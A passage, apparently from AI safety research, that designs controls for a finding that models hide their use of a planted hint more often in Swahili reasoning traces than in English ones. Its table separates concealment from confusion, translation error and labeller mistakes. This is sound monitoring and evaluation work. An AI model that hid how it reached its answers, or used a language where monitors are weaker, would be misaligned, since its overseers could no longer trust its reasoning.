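Suppose the deception rate is clearly higher in Swahili than in English when the labelling question allows the rates to differ. Models might conceal the hint more in Swahili, or the complex hint might confuse them more. Translation might also have changed the questions or hints, or the labeller might misread Swahili. The table shows the result to expect if only one of these explanations is true, where "gap" means the difference between the two deception rates.

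| Control | More concealment in Swahili | More confusion in Swahili | Faulty translation | Labeller misreads Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the questions without a hint and count the answers | The hint adds mostly Cs | The hint adds about as many Bs and Ds as Cs | Depends on the error | The hint affects answers as it does in English |
| Give K and Q values that lead to C | Gap remains | Gap shrinks | Gap remains, unless the error concerned K and Q | Gap remains |
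| Use human translations of the questions and hints, checked by a second reader | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap shrinks | Gap remains |
| Have the labeller read the Swahili traces in English translation | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap shrinks |
| Have Swahili speakers label the traces, with "confused" as an option | They confirm the concealment | They choose "confused" more often than in English | They find traces that answer a different question or hint | They reject more of the labeller's verdicts than in English |
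| Plant traces that admit or hide the hint | Labeller is equally accurate in both languages | Equally accurate | Equally accurate | Less accurate in Swahili |
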